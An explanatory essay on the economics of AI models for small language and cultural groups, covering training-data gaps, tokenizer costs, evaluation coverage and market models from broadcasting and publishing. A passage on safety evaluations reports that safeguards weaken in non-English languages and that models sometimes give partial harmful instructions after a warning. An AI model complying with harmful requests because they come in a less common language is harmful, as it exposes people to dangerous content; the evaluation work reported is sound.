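# Can markets sustain AI models that serve small linguistic and cultural populations?

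## What does it mean for an AI model to serve a small population?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue text, answer questions and translate. People use these models to draft letters, study, check their rights and write software, mostly through products like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A few companies build the strongest models and sell them all over the world. Making a model work well in one more language takes text, skilled speakers and testing, and much of this costs the same whether the language has four hundred thousand speakers or four hundred million. So a company that depends on sales has less reason to do this work for a small group.

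A small population here means a group with its own language or culture that is too small to attract much commercial investment by itself. Some of these groups have their own language, such as the speakers of Maltese, of the Sámi languages in northern Europe, and of Māori in New Zealand. Others share a large language with people of other cultures. For example, the Druze of Lebanon and Syria speak Arabic, and British Quakers speak English. A model that writes faultless Arabic may still describe a Druze funeral incorrectly.

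Small groups that speak a large language are easy to overlook, because a model that writes their language seems to serve them already. The computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo, interviewed in Stanford HAI's *Closing the Digital Divide in AI* (2025), gives two reasons to doubt this. Tatsu Hashimoto put questions from Pew opinion surveys to language models and found that many answered much as Californians would. Diyi Yang showed that models can make systematic errors with African American dialects of English. Black Americans and Americans outside California are both large populations. If models serve them poorly in English, the language with the most text, they are unlikely to serve a sect of fifty thousand better by default.

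### Small and low-resource

Most research on this subject concerns "low-resource" languages, which have little digital text, speech or labelled data to train on. Having little data is different from having few speakers. Swahili has some 200 million speakers, by Koyejo's figure, and Welsh has fewer than one million. Yet *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025), a collection of web text in over a thousand languages, contains about 570 million words of Swahili and 523 million of Welsh. It contains 32 billion words of Norwegian Bokmål, which has about five million speakers.

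Researchers use the label "low-resource" loosely. *ABAQUS* (Massoud and Ahmadi, 2026) found that papers had applied it to 1,073 languages, with anywhere from a few hundred speakers to more than a billion. According to *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), definitions draw on four things: a community's political and financial position, its human and digital resources, the existing data and descriptions of the language, and the say its speakers have over the technology. *Overcoming Data Scarcity in Generative Language Modelling for Low-Resource Languages* (McGiff and Nikolov, 2025) reviewed 54 studies and found that the "low-resource" languages that appeared most often were Bengali and then Hindi, which each have hundreds of millions of speakers.

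Massoud and Ahmadi also scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on the resources available for them, such as text collections, models, tests and dictionaries. Scores rise only moderately with the number of speakers (a rank correlation of 0.46). Basque and Welsh score far higher than their size would predict, which the researchers attribute to dedicated work by institutions and communities. Malay scores only 24, largely because researchers file text from the wider Malay-Indonesian family under Indonesian, so some apparent scarcity comes from how text is labelled.

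The difference between having few speakers and having little data matters for any argument about markets. A language with 200 million speakers and little data has many potential customers, and commerce may fill the data gap as those speakers come online and have money to spend, but Maltese will never have a market that size. A determined public effort can produce data for a small language, as it has for Basque and Welsh, but it cannot enlarge the market by much.

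### Four parts of serving well

"Works in Maltese" could mean several different things, including fluency, local knowledge, fit with local norms, and safe behaviour.

Fluency is the easiest to define. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025) defines a text as fluent when it is natural, grammatical and easy to read, as though a native speaker had written it. A fluent text can still be factually wrong.

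Local knowledge is what a well-informed neighbour would know, such as which office issues a fishing licence or what the new tenancy law changed. A model can lack this knowledge in any language, including English.

Fit with local norms concerns manners and judgement. Koyejo describes Vietnamese material, machine-translated from other languages, in which the phrases made sense word by word but were culturally quite wrong. Researchers use the broader term cultural alignment for how well a model's knowledge, assumptions and judgements fit those of the people using it.

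Safe behaviour means that a model declines to help with a violent crime, keeps private information private and resists attempts to trick it, whatever the language of the request. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that government AI institutes from several countries jointly tested this in ten languages. Safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, generally by no more than 10 to 15%. The gap also appeared in Mandarin and Japanese, so it is not limited to small languages, though gibberish was more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. In some languages, the models opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions.

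The two models in that test, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, are now old. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) dates the test to February 2025. A newer and much smaller test in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) had a similar result. One model gave no unsafe answers to 75 prompts in English, but gave between five and eight in each of five other languages. One program translated the prompts and another graded the answers, so a few of those failures may be measurement errors.

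A population can have some of these four things without the others. British Quakers get fluent answers because they speak English, but those answers may be wrong about how a Quaker meeting makes decisions. A Māori speaker may get correct facts in stilted Māori.

### How companies make a model, and where a population drops out

Developers begin by collecting text, mostly from copies of the public web. They then run a language identifier, a small program that guesses each page's language and sorts the pages by language. Penedo and colleagues explain that if the identifier has no label for a language, pages in that language are deleted or filed under another one. Identifiers are often unreliable even for languages they have labels for. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight popular identifiers on real web text in 109 language varieties, labeled by native speakers.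 Even counting only the languages they claim to cover, most scored in the 60s on a scale where 100 means that the program finds every line in a language and mislabels none.

Data quality is worst for small languages that are closely related to a large one. Penedo and colleagues found cases in which pages in the larger language made up more than 90% of the smaller one's dataset. They filtered out many of these pages, but the remaining text was narrow in range. In 70% of their 1,868 datasets (one for each pairing of language and script), more than half the documents came from Bible or Wikipedia sites. A model trained on such a dataset gets a lot of scripture and very little of how people write to each other. A group that shares a large language with others has no dataset of its own. Its writing is mixed in with the rest of the English or Arabic, and the language label doesn't show how much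 of it there is.

Next, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes. Developers build the tokenizer's vocabulary from sample text, so common English words become single tokens, while words from languages that are rare in the sample break into several. In *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, Ovcharov (2026) found that six tokenizers averaged 3.10 tokens per word for Maltese and 1.23 for English. Text that needs more tokens costs more, because providers charge by the token, and takes longer to generate, because a model produces its answer one token at a time. Less of the conversation also fits in the model's input, because a model can process only a limited number of tokens at once.

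Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, measured 20 African languages and found that they need a median of 1.88 times as many tokens per word as English on GPT-5's tokenizer, rising to 8.92 times for Bambara in the N'Ko script. Counting per word overstates the burden for languages such as Zulu, which put into one word what English spreads over several. The penalty is still real, and Somide stresses that users cannot remove it because the developer fixes the vocabulary before training. It also depends more on the developer's choices than on the size of the population. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, compared the same content in Bengali and English and found that Bengali needs 1.56 times as many tokens on GPT-4o and about 4.5 times as many on the tokenizers of the Qwen2.5 and Mistral model families.

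The model then goes through pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens. It learns words and facts better when they come up often. Penedo and colleagues' collection holds over a thousand times as much Russian as Welsh. Models partly make up for such gaps by carrying over what they learn between languages; Koyejo gives the example of Spanish and Portuguese. Basque has no known relatives and presumably gains less. A model can carry over grammar and general reasoning from other languages, but not facts recorded only in Basque.

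A pretrained model continues text but does not answer questions helpfully. Developers teach it to do so in post-training, using example conversations and human judgements of good and bad answers, and they also shape what it refuses at this stage. Few small languages have such examples. Samuel and colleagues report that even Norwegian Bokmål has no instruction data written by native speakers. Developers usually substitute machine translations from English, which contain traces of English phrasing that the model copies.

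Samuel and colleagues trained a model to answer questions in Norwegian without using translated answers. They started with a model that had already learned fluent Norwegian in pretraining and trained it on 1,000 English conversations to teach it the question-and-answer format. They then had it write its own Norwegian answers and rewarded those that a second model judged to be good. In paired comparisons, native speakers preferred its prose to that of a model trained on translated answers 67.5% of the time. But the method preserves fluency that the model already has from pretraining, and Norwegian had 32 billion words of web text for that. The method would probably not work as well for a language with a hundredth as much text.

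Safety training has a similar gap. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that developers have designed safety training mainly around English and that it does not transfer reliably to other languages. A model that refuses a harmful request in English may comply with the same request in a language less common in its training data.

Last, developers test the model, but the tests leave out most languages. Massoud and Ahmadi found only 210 of their 8,168 languages in any of the nine multilingual tests they checked. They left out tests made for a single language family, so the number of languages with a test is somewhat higher. If a language has no test, nobody can check a company's claim to support it. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page gives scores for its current Claude models on Global-MMLU, a set of exam questions in 42 languages.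 It adds that Claude is capable in many other languages but gives no scores for them, so customers who use those languages must assess Claude themselves.

Even when a language is listed, the model may have been tested in it only with translated questions. Global-MMLU was developed from a set of English exam questions, so a high score is good evidence that a model can follow and reason in a language, but weaker evidence that it knows the country. Vij and colleagues translated more than 6,000 safety prompts and similarly concluded that literal translation is not enough and that testers need to adapt each prompt to the culture. A table of languages also leaves out groups that are not defined by a language, such as Quakers and Druze.

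### Three routes

Three kinds of AI model can serve a small population: general, adapted and dedicated. A company builds a general model for the world market, and people use it in many languages; Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all run on such models. Developers make an adapted model by training someone else's open-weight model further on one language or culture. Anyone can download and change an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. NorMistral, the Norwegian model that Samuel and colleagues used, is adapted from Mistral Nemo, a model from the French company Mistral. Developers train a dedicated model from the start for one language or a small group of languages.

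Stanford HAI's *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025) classifies models differently, by the number of languages they cover. It separates massively multilingual models, which cover a hundred or more languages and mostly come from large American firms, from regional models that cover ten to twenty and models for a single language or culture. This classification is a useful guide to who builds what, but who pays for pretraining matters more for the economics. The company behind a general model pays for pretraining once and spreads the cost over all its customers. The makers of an adapted model pay only for the further training, but they depend on another organisation to keep releasing good open-weight models. The makers of a dedicated model choose their own text and tokenizer, but they pay the full cost of training and give up much of what the model could have learned from other languages.

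Cultural groups who share a widely spoken language can, in principle, take the same three routes. If the general model falls short, an adapted model is probably the most realistic option, since it is already fluent in the language and its makers need to add only the group's knowledge and norms.

### Doing it again for every generation

Companies replace their leading models within months, and a new model may come with a new tokenizer, a new mixture of text and new post-training. A model that writes good Maltese may therefore be followed by one that doesn't. Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance*, from the translation trade press, points out that OpenAI's GPT-5-main scored marginally below the older o3-high in all 13 languages of a translated exam. The comparison is a little unfair, because o3-high reasons at length before it answers and GPT-5-main does not, but finding the differences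 still required running the test in each language.

Results also vary among one company's models. In an earlier edition of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page, five Claude models scored between 52.7% and 80.3% of their own English scores in Yoruba, while all five stayed above 93% in Korean. A Yoruba speaker who switched to a weaker model would therefore lose far more than a Korean speaker, who might barely notice the change.

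Sustaining a model for a small population therefore means repeatedly collecting new text as laws, names and slang change, then post-training the model and testing it with native speakers again. Koyejo notes that a company can keep one big model up to date much more easily than hundreds of separate ones, which favours the general model. When a better open-weight model appears, a team that has adapted an older one can adapt the new model, if it still has the money and staff. Otherwise it can keep the old one and gradually lose users to a general model that reasons better but writes their language worse.

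## Why do markets with high fixed costs leave small groups with less?

Much of the cost of adding a language does not depend on how many people speak it, so a company that relies on sales revenue needs enough paying speakers to cover that cost.

### The break-even size

Suppose that serving a language costs a company a fixed amount F each year, that a share a of its speakers pay for the product, and that each paying customer brings in a yearly margin m, meaning the price less what it costs to serve that customer. If the language has N speakers, the company earns N × a × m from it. It breaks even when this equals F, so the smallest language that pays its way has N* speakers, where

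N* = F / (a × m)

As an illustration, suppose F is €2 million a year, a is 5%, and m is €24 a year, or €2 a month. Each speaker then brings in an average of €1.20 a year, so the company needs about 1.67 million speakers to break even. A language with 400,000 speakers would bring in only €480,000, and the company would lose about €1.5 million on it every year. To break even, it would have to cut its costs by about three quarters, get 21% of speakers to pay, or earn €100 a year from each customer. In a language with 40 million speakers, the same €2 million comes to €1 per customer.

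The threshold also depends on the kind of model. For a general model, F is only the cost of adding the language, while for a dedicated model it is the whole cost of training. A language can therefore be large enough for a general model to serve at a profit but far too small to support a model of its own.

The share who pay and the margin vary too. Speakers who would have bought the product in English anyway don't count towards a, which can make a much smaller where nearly everyone is bilingual. Income also affects the share who pay. A language with 20 million speakers, of whom 0.3% pay, has the same 60,000 customers as one with 1.2 million speakers, of whom 5% pay. The margin shrinks where text takes more tokens. By Ovcharov's counts, Maltese needs about two and a half times as many tokens per word as English, and a company that charges a flat subscription bears the extra cost. If m fell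 from €24 to €12, the break-even size would double to 3.3 million.

The number of speakers affects a product's quality as well as whether it exists. Suppose that spending another €1 million a year on native-speaker testing would raise the share of speakers who pay from 5% to 6%. The extra percentage point would bring in €0.24 a year per speaker of the language, so the spending would pay for itself only above about 4.2 million speakers. A language with 2 million speakers would get a product, but a worse one than a language with 10 million.

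### Products worth making that nobody makes

A product can be worth more to its users than it costs to make and still lose money, because a seller rarely collects everything the product is worth to them. The economist Michael Spence built this point into a model of competition in 1976. As Waldfogel (1999) explains in *Preference Externalities*, sellers in Spence's model offer a product only if its revenue covers its costs. Whether it does depends on how far they can charge different customers different prices and how much business similar products take away.

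Suppose 40,000 people would like an assistant in their own language, and the most they would pay for a year's use is spread evenly from nothing to €100. The assistant is worth €50 a year to them on average, or €2 million in total. It costs €1.2 million a year to provide, however many people use it. If the company has to charge everybody the same price, €50 brings in the most revenue. Half of them buy at that price, which brings in only €1 million. The company would lose money, so it does not make the product.

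Those 20,000 buyers would have valued the product at €75 on average and paid €50. The €25 difference, or €500,000 across all buyers, is consumer surplus. Dixit and Stiglitz, in *Monopolistic Competition and Optimum Product Diversity*, state that a product should exist if its revenue and consumer surplus together cover its costs. This product passes that test, with a combined €1.5 million against a cost of €1.2 million, but nobody makes it. If the company could charge each person exactly what the product was worth to them, it would collect the full €2 million and make the product.

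When buyers' values are spread evenly from zero, as they are here, a seller charging a single price can collect at most half of the total value, so a product worth nearly twice its cost can go unmade. This seldom matters for large groups, because half the value of a popular product usually covers its cost many times over. For a small group, the total value is more likely to fall between one and two times the cost, where the product is worth making but no single price would recover its cost.

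Dixit and Stiglitz study economies of scale, but they also list external effects and distributive justice as reasons a market may produce the wrong things. Both can apply to a small language. People who never use a chatbot may be glad that schoolchildren can use one in the language, but no seller can charge them for that. Speakers may also have a claim in fairness to a service that costs more than they would pay. There could be a good case for the service on either ground, even if revenue and consumer surplus together fell short of its cost.

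### Why rivals crowd into the majority's market

More competitors do not necessarily help small groups. In 1952 the economist Peter Steiner worked out why rival broadcasters can all end up offering the same kind of programme. Suppose 80 of 100 viewers want programme A and 20 want programme B, people watch their first choice or nothing, and advertisers pay the same for every viewer. Three rival channels would all show A and get almost 27 viewers each, because a channel that switched to B would get only 20. A fourth channel would get 20 viewers with either programme, and only a fifth channel would do better with B.

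A single company that owned all the channels would show A on one and B on a second, provided that the revenue from 20 viewers covered the cost of B. It would then reach all 100 people, whereas a second channel showing A would only take viewers from its first.

The smaller a group is, the more stations a market needs before one serves that group. *Broadcasting, advertising finance and the rationale for public broadcasting* (Anderson, Kind and Schjelderup, 2006) restates Steiner's argument with an audience in which 70% want rock, 20% want country and 10% want opera. The first three stations all play rock. The fourth plays country, and opera listeners are guaranteed a station only when there are ten.

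Steiner's monopolist serves the minority only because the minority won't watch anything else. In 1977 the economist Jack Beebe considered viewers who will accept a second choice. If the 20 would watch A when B is missing, the monopolist can attract all 100 viewers with one programme and gains nothing by paying for another. Competition may not help either. Anderson and colleagues describe three equal groups who prefer sport, news and documentaries respectively, but would all accept a game show. Two rival channels both show the game show, so nobody gets a first choice. Each channel does this because half of all viewers is a larger audience than the third it would get by showing one group's favourite. Speakers of a small language who also read English are in much the same position as these viewers.

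Advertisers pay more to reach some people than others, so a group's weight in the market depends on its value to advertisers as well as its size. In another of Anderson and colleagues' examples, 51% of viewers are in their twenties and want sitcoms, while 49% are older and want nature programmes. Advertisers pay three times as much to reach a viewer in their twenties. Three commercial channels would then all show sitcoms, each to 17% of the audience, and the older 49% would get no nature programmes.

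Steiner's reasoning applies loosely to AI, because a channel can show only one programme at a time, while a general model can handle many languages. A company can add Welsh without giving up English, but it still has to decide how to spend additional money, and Steiner's reasoning applies to that decision. Becoming slightly better than a rival at English can win over some of the rival's customers. Spending the same money on Welsh might do more good for users and still earn less.

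### Who benefits from whose company

People in Fargo, North Dakota, can get Afghan food only if enough others there want it too. Waldfogel uses this example to explain what he calls a preference externality, in which people who want something make it more likely that others with the same taste can get it. *Preference Externalities in Media Markets* (Anderson and Waldfogel, 2015) attributes the effect in media to high fixed costs and audiences with different tastes. AI models also have high fixed costs, and small linguistic and cultural groups are audiences with different tastes.

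Radio is a good place to measure the effect because a station costs the same to run however many people listen, and broadcast signals don't reach far, so each city is a separate market. Waldfogel compared 246 American radio markets in 1997. They had an average of 24.5 commercial stations, of which 1.9 were Black-targeted, meaning their format had a mostly Black audience nationwide. Tastes differed sharply by race, with these formats drawing 61% of Black listening and about 3% of white listening.

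Black listeners gained from living near other Black listeners, but not from the much larger white audience in the same city. A market had 6.9 more Black-targeted stations for each extra million Black residents and 0.6 fewer for each extra million white residents. The share of Black residents tuned in at any time rose by about three percentage points for each extra million Black residents and did not change with the number of white residents.

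Waldfogel's comparison of cities at one moment cannot rule out every other explanation, because cities differ in many ways besides population. He did control for region and for how many people drive to work, and he found the same pattern in markets with under 750,000 people, which makes a shortage of frequencies an unlikely cause. A lack of interest in radio doesn't explain the small number of Black-targeted stations either, because Black residents listened to more radio than white residents did.

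The arrival of one group can also make another worse off. Waldfogel illustrates this with fruit sellers who each need ten customers to stay in business. A town has five people who eat only apples and five who prefer bananas but will eat apples. An apple seller gets all ten and survives. Then five people arrive who eat only bananas. A banana seller can now open with ten customers, so the apple seller is left with five and closes, and the apple eaters have nothing to buy. If a seller needed only one customer, both fruits would be on sale throughout. The apple eaters had depended on neighbours who preferred bananas. A small-language product whose customers are mostly bilingual could likewise lose them when a better English one appears.

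In the radio data, this harm came mainly from the minority and fell on the majority. An extra million Black residents was associated with 12.8 fewer white-targeted stations, presumably because Black listeners left those stations once they had their own. White listening barely changed, though, since every market had at least seven white-targeted stations, enough that losing several made little difference to the majority.

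With newspapers, a larger majority can leave a minority with less. The typical American city has many radio stations but only one major daily paper, so readers with different tastes have to share it. In an account of Waldfogel's 2007 book *The Tyranny of the Market*, the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton reports that Black residents are more likely to read the paper in cities with more Black residents, as with radio. But they are less likely to subscribe in cities with more white residents, because the editors pitch the paper towards white readers.

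For a small group that shares a widely spoken language with others, a general model is more like a single newspaper than a dial of radio stations. British Quakers use the same few models as everyone else who writes English, and developers decide in post-training what most customers would consider a good answer. Unlike a newspaper, a model can give different readers different answers, but whether it does this well depends on what its developers have taught it about each group.

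### Less variety or too little?

None of this shows that small groups get less than they should. If a product costs the same to make for 500 people as for 5,000, it is reasonable to make more products for the 5,000. Waldfogel accepts that it may well be best for small groups to have fewer options, because another product might be worth less to them than it costs to make.

*Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities* (Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel, 2014) uses an example to separate the two questions. A majority has 1,000 members and a minority has 500, and each group uses only products made for it. The first product for a group attracts a quarter of its members, the second attracts another eighth, the third another sixteenth, and so on. Products for the same group share its customers equally. Each product costs 100 to make and each customer pays 1, so sellers enter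 as long as a new product would get at least 100 customers.

| Products for the group | Majority: customers in total | Majority: customers per product | Minority: customers in total | Minority: customers per product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 250 | 125 | 125 |
| 2 | 375 | 188 | 188 | 94 |
| 3 | 438 | 146 | 219 | 73 |
| 4 | 469 | 117 | 234 | 59 |
| 5 | 484 | 97 | 242 | 48 |

The market supplies four products for the majority and one for the minority. The majority's fourth product has 117 customers, but it takes 86 of them from the first three products and only 31 are new. A second product for the minority would cost the same and bring in about 62 new customers, but nobody makes it because its total of 94 customers would be too few to cover that cost.

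If there is enough money for five products, making three for the majority and two for the minority serves the most people. The market makes only one for the minority. Even the efficient split gives the minority fewer products than the majority, so only the loss of its second product is inefficient.

The cause is that sellers count every customer as income, including those they take from one another. In a large market with several similar products, most of a newcomer's customers come from its rivals. Berry and colleagues show that, when each group uses only its own products, the market outcome is what a planner would choose who valued each extra customer at

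price × (customers of the newest product ÷ people it newly brings in)

For the majority in the example, this is 117 ÷ 31, or about 3.75. For the minority, it is 125 ÷ 125, or 1. The result is the same as if someone had decided that a majority customer was worth almost four minority customers, even though no seller dislikes the minority.

Berry and colleagues then estimated these weights for American radio in 2005, in 127 markets for Black and white listeners and 83 for Hispanic and non-Hispanic listeners. They used audience figures to estimate how many listeners one more station of each kind would attract, and inferred running costs from the fact that existing stations stay in business and one more has not opened. In both comparisons, a dollar spent on an additional minority-targeted station would have brought in nearly 40% more new listeners than a dollar spent on an additional majority-targeted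 one. The implied weights were two to three times as high for white listeners as for Black ones, and 1.5 to 2 times as high for non-Hispanic listeners as for Hispanic ones.

Those ranges assume that advertisers pay about a third less to reach a minority listener, which fits earlier evidence on what stations earn. If advertisers paid the same for everyone, the gap between white and Black listeners would shrink to between 1.5 and 1.9, and the lower estimate is not clearly different from no gap. The Hispanic gap would mostly be too small to distinguish from statistical noise. So part of the measured bias comes from what advertisers pay, and fixed costs alone produce a smaller bias than the headline figures.

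The Black and Hispanic results differ because of how often people listened to stations aimed at other groups. About a tenth of white listening went to Black-targeted stations, while non-Hispanic people hardly ever listened to Spanish-language ones. Hispanic listeners spent about half their listening time on stations aimed at others, and Black listeners only about a quarter. When Berry and colleagues recalculated the Black and white weights using the Hispanic pattern of cross-listening, the bias reversed, and the weight on Black listeners was about 30% higher than the weight on white ones.

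A small language probably resembles the Spanish-language case more closely. Hardly anyone except Maltese speakers will use a model for its Maltese, and many Maltese speakers also use English products. A market that offers small languages little is therefore not necessarily heavily biased against all of them. The case for bias is stronger where people know only the small language, because, like the minority in the worked example, they use their own product or none.

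### Does digital distribution solve the problem?

The economist Tyler Cowen reviewed Waldfogel's book *The Tyranny of the Market* on the blog Marginal Revolution in 2007. He called it the best non-technical treatment of how fixed costs limit variety, but rejected its main conclusion, that markets fail to prevent a tyranny of the majority. He could think of "very few areas of my life, if any" in which markets made him follow the majority's wishes. The book opens with how hard it is to find radio stations in thinly populated places. Cowen would have started with satellite radio, which reaches those places, as does internet radio.

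Cowen had two further criticisms of the book. First, it gives $900 million as the average cost of developing a drug without mentioning regulation, so government rules may account for some of what looks like an unavoidable fixed cost. Second, he thinks the real constraint, where there is one, is how little attention customers have to spare. Shops could stock far more than they do, but they keep to a narrow range to project a clear image. Limited attention also matters for AI, because a community can publish a good model in its own language and still find that most speakers open ChatGPT out of habit.

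The two economists disagree less about distribution than the review suggests. Waldfogel had already argued in 1999 that satellite and internet radio would help people whose tastes differ from their neighbours'. A national channel can serve a listener in Fargo who wants rock en español, even if few others in Fargo do, because it can draw such listeners from the whole country. N in the break-even formula then counts fans everywhere rather than in one city.

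By 2007 he was more guarded. Knowledge at Wharton reports his view that trade and the internet help but do not fully solve the problem. When a product's fixed costs are high even compared with the world market, selling it abroad can make it less suited to its earlier customers. His example is Hollywood, which found large audiences in Japan and Europe and turned towards action films that export well, at the expense of Americans who preferred dialogue. The strongest AI models are also very expensive to develop and made for a world market. As their makers win customers in large new countries, the models could become less suited to a small group's tastes.

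Joining up scattered customers helps most when a group is large in total but thinly spread, like Spanish speakers in the northern United States. It can also help a small cultural group whose members live in many countries. It does much less for Maltese, because companies already sell models online to the whole world, so N already includes every Maltese speaker with an internet connection. The other way to reach break-even is to make products cheaper to tailor. For example, Knowledge at Wharton mentions that drug companies hope to design medicines for small groups of patients based on their genes. With the illustrative figures above, 400,000 speakers could support a product that costs €480,000 a year, but not one that costs €2 million.

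## What changes when speakers of a small language also know a larger one?

Most people on the Caribbean islands of Curaçao and Aruba speak Papiamentu (spelled Papiamento on Aruba) at home and also know Dutch, English and Spanish. In *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) asked 42 university students there about the languages they use. Of these students, 83% named Papiamentu as a language they use with friends, and 74% named it for family. But 67% mostly use English with AI systems, even though English was not the most common language with friends, with family or at university. A company that sells these students an AI model in English already has them as customers, so it would earn little more by improving its Papiamentu.

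### Counting only additional customers

The break-even example in the previous section treated every paying customer as additional, meaning someone who would not have paid the company if its product didn't support the small language. With fixed costs of €2 million a year, 5% of speakers paying and €24 a year from each, the company needed about 1.67 million speakers. If nine in ten of those customers would have subscribed anyway and used the product in English, only 0.5% of speakers are additional customers, and the break-even size rises to 16.7 million speakers. A language with 400,000 speakers would have 20,000 paying customers, but only 2,000 of them would be additional, and they would bring in €48,000 a year.

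Supporting a language brings a company extra revenue only from customers who would leave if it were dropped. If a company dropped Maltese, some customers would carry on in English. The company would lose no revenue from them and might save money, because small languages usually need more tokens. Others, most likely those who know no larger language well, would stop paying for AI altogether. A third group would move to a rival with better Maltese. The company has good reason to keep these customers, but the industry as a whole earns nothing extra from them.

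### When each product has one language

The economist Ramon Caminal (2010) argues in *Markets and linguistic diversity* that the presence of bilingual consumers can bias a market against minority languages. In his model, consumers care about both the content and the language of a book, film or newspaper. Everyone in the minority understands the majority language but prefers their own. They will sometimes accept the majority language to get content they like, or less interesting content to get their own language.

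Caminal first assumes that each product can appear in only one language. A mix of products in the two languages is then usually best for society as a whole. Some minority readers have no strong preference between newspapers, so they gain more from reading in their own language than they lose by taking their second-favourite paper. Some products should therefore be in the minority's language if the minority is large enough and cares enough about language.

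When speakers of a small language also know a larger one, companies have less reason to make products in the small language. Where prices don't vary with language, as in most cinemas, a company wants as many customers as possible, and the majority language reaches more of them because the minority understands it too. If prices can vary, a company might specialise in the minority language and charge more, but Caminal explains in *Llengua catalana, mitjans i mercat*, a plain-language chapter on the same model, that this is profitable only when very little else is available in that language. Even then, the company cannot charge readers for the full benefit they get, so the market supplies too few products in the minority language.

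### When companies can add a second version

The outcome can change if a company can translate its product and sell both versions. Suppose two Spanish-language newspapers compete for 1,000 readers. Of these, 700 read only Spanish, while 300 also read Catalan, prefer it and don't mind which paper they take. Each paper has 500 readers and earns €100 a year per reader. A paper that switched entirely to Catalan would have only 300 readers. If it added a Catalan edition instead, it would keep its 500 readers and take 150 from its rival, earning another €15,000 a year. The rival could then win those 150 back with a Catalan edition of its own.

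Suppose also that reading in Catalan is worth an extra €60 a year to each of the 300, or €18,000 in total, and that both editions sell at the same price. The outcome then depends on how much an edition costs to produce.

| Yearly cost of one Catalan edition | Catalan editions published | Total cost | Value to readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| €16,000 | 0 | €0 | €0 |
| €10,000 | 2 | €20,000 | €18,000 |
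| €1,000 | 2 | €2,000 | €18,000 |

If an edition costs €16,000, neither paper publishes one, even though it would be worth more than it costs. If it costs €10,000, both papers publish one. A single edition could serve all 300 readers, and the papers together spend more than the readers gain. If it costs €1,000, the second edition is still unnecessary but wastes little.

Caminal's general result follows the same pattern. When translation is expensive, too few products are available in the minority language, but sufficiently cheap translation can turn that shortfall into an excess, because companies add versions to take each other's customers. His 2015 English summary adds that an excess arises only where the minority language's share of products is disproportionately high for the size of the minority, as in the example, where half the editions are in Catalan and 30% of readers prefer it.

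This works only if companies compete. One owner of both newspapers would already have all 1,000 readers and would gain nothing from a Catalan edition, however cheap. Caminal suspects that so few films reach Catalan cinemas in Catalan because the large film distributors cooperate. Mallén-Alberdi (2023), in *The Effect of Competition on Language Diversity in the Movie-Theatre Industry*, tested this idea on ten months of screenings in Catalonia. He estimated that concentration among distributors cut the Catalan share by about four percentage points, and that perfect competition would increase the number of films in Catalan by 96%. Concentration among cinemas mattered only for children's films.

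### Why Catalan theatre does well and Catalan cinema does not

Catalonia is a good place to look for the shortfall because most people there know both Catalan and Spanish. According to Caminal's chapter, an average of about 24% of viewing of general television channels from 1999 to 2008 was in Catalan, all of it on public stations. Catalan's average share over the same period was 43% for general radio, 22% for paid daily newspapers, about 20% for books other than textbooks, and 3% for cinema. In a 2003 survey, nearly half of respondents named Catalan as their own or usual language and 44% named Spanish. By 2008, the figures were 36% for Catalan and 46% for Spanish.

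Public stations also supplied much of the Catalan radio. Caminal calls the presence of private stations significant in the chapter but calls their share small in the later English summary.

The best evidence that low consumption in Catalan doesn't simply reflect a preference for Spanish comes from *El Periódico*, a newspaper that published the same content in both languages. About 45% of its readers chose the Catalan edition, roughly double the Catalan share of the daily press as a whole. Caminal acknowledges that readers of one newspaper may not be typical, but they could choose freely between the languages, which cinema audiences often could not. According to Catalan News' *Cinemas offer only 2.8% of sessions in Catalan language*, two-thirds of Catalan screenings took place between 3pm and 7pm, partly because many were children's films, while about half of all cinema-goers went after 7pm.

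Market size partly explains why some products appear in Catalan more often than others. Spanish reaches 46 million people in Spain and around 400 million worldwide, while only a few million people outside Catalonia know Catalan. Caminal (2025), in *The Language and Geographic Scope of Cultural and Media Products*, argues that the choice of language depends on how much of the content is aimed at local people. A play about life in Barcelona, staged in Barcelona, has few customers in Madrid to lose, so its producers can use Catalan at little cost, but a film made for all of Spain could lose many. Private companies accordingly supply a large share of theatre in Catalan, almost no cinema or television, and an intermediate share of books and radio. Caminal still finds too few products in the minority language, even where local content is plentiful.

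More recent figures show the same order. Catalan News' *Catalan in culture* (2025) reports a survey in which 56% of respondents said the last play they saw was in Catalan, compared with 26% for the last book they read and 5% for the last video game they played. The cinema figure was also 26%, but ticket data in Diari Catalunya's *Catalan achieves second-best historical cinema share in 2025* show a share of 7.84% in 2024, which was itself a record, so people may overstate how much they consume in Catalan. The share of habitual Catalan speakers in the population, with which these figures are compared, has also changed. The Institut d'Estudis Catalans (IEC) puts it at 32.6% in 2023.

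General AI models, like video games, are made for the whole world. A town hall assistant or a tutor that follows the local school curriculum is more like a play, which serves a local audience. If Caminal is right, private companies are more likely to offer these local products in the small language than to offer a general model in it.

### If AI makes a language version nearly free

Caminal expected new technology to make dubbing and translation cheaper, which would lead private companies to offer more in minority languages, such as sports broadcasts with optional Catalan commentary. AI translation is making that possible. He also warned that translations are not a perfect substitute for original work, and that readers might get plenty of novels in Catalan while writers still had little reason to write in it.

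A company that adds Maltese to a general AI model is in the same position as the newspaper with two editions. If adding a language were nearly free, several companies might do it just to keep customers from leaving. *Català digital* (2026), by Accent Obert, the foundation that runs the .cat internet domain, reports that all 12 leading commercial chatbots can hold a written conversation in Catalan. Only four list Catalan as a supported language, so the others' ability to use it may be largely a by-product of training on the web.

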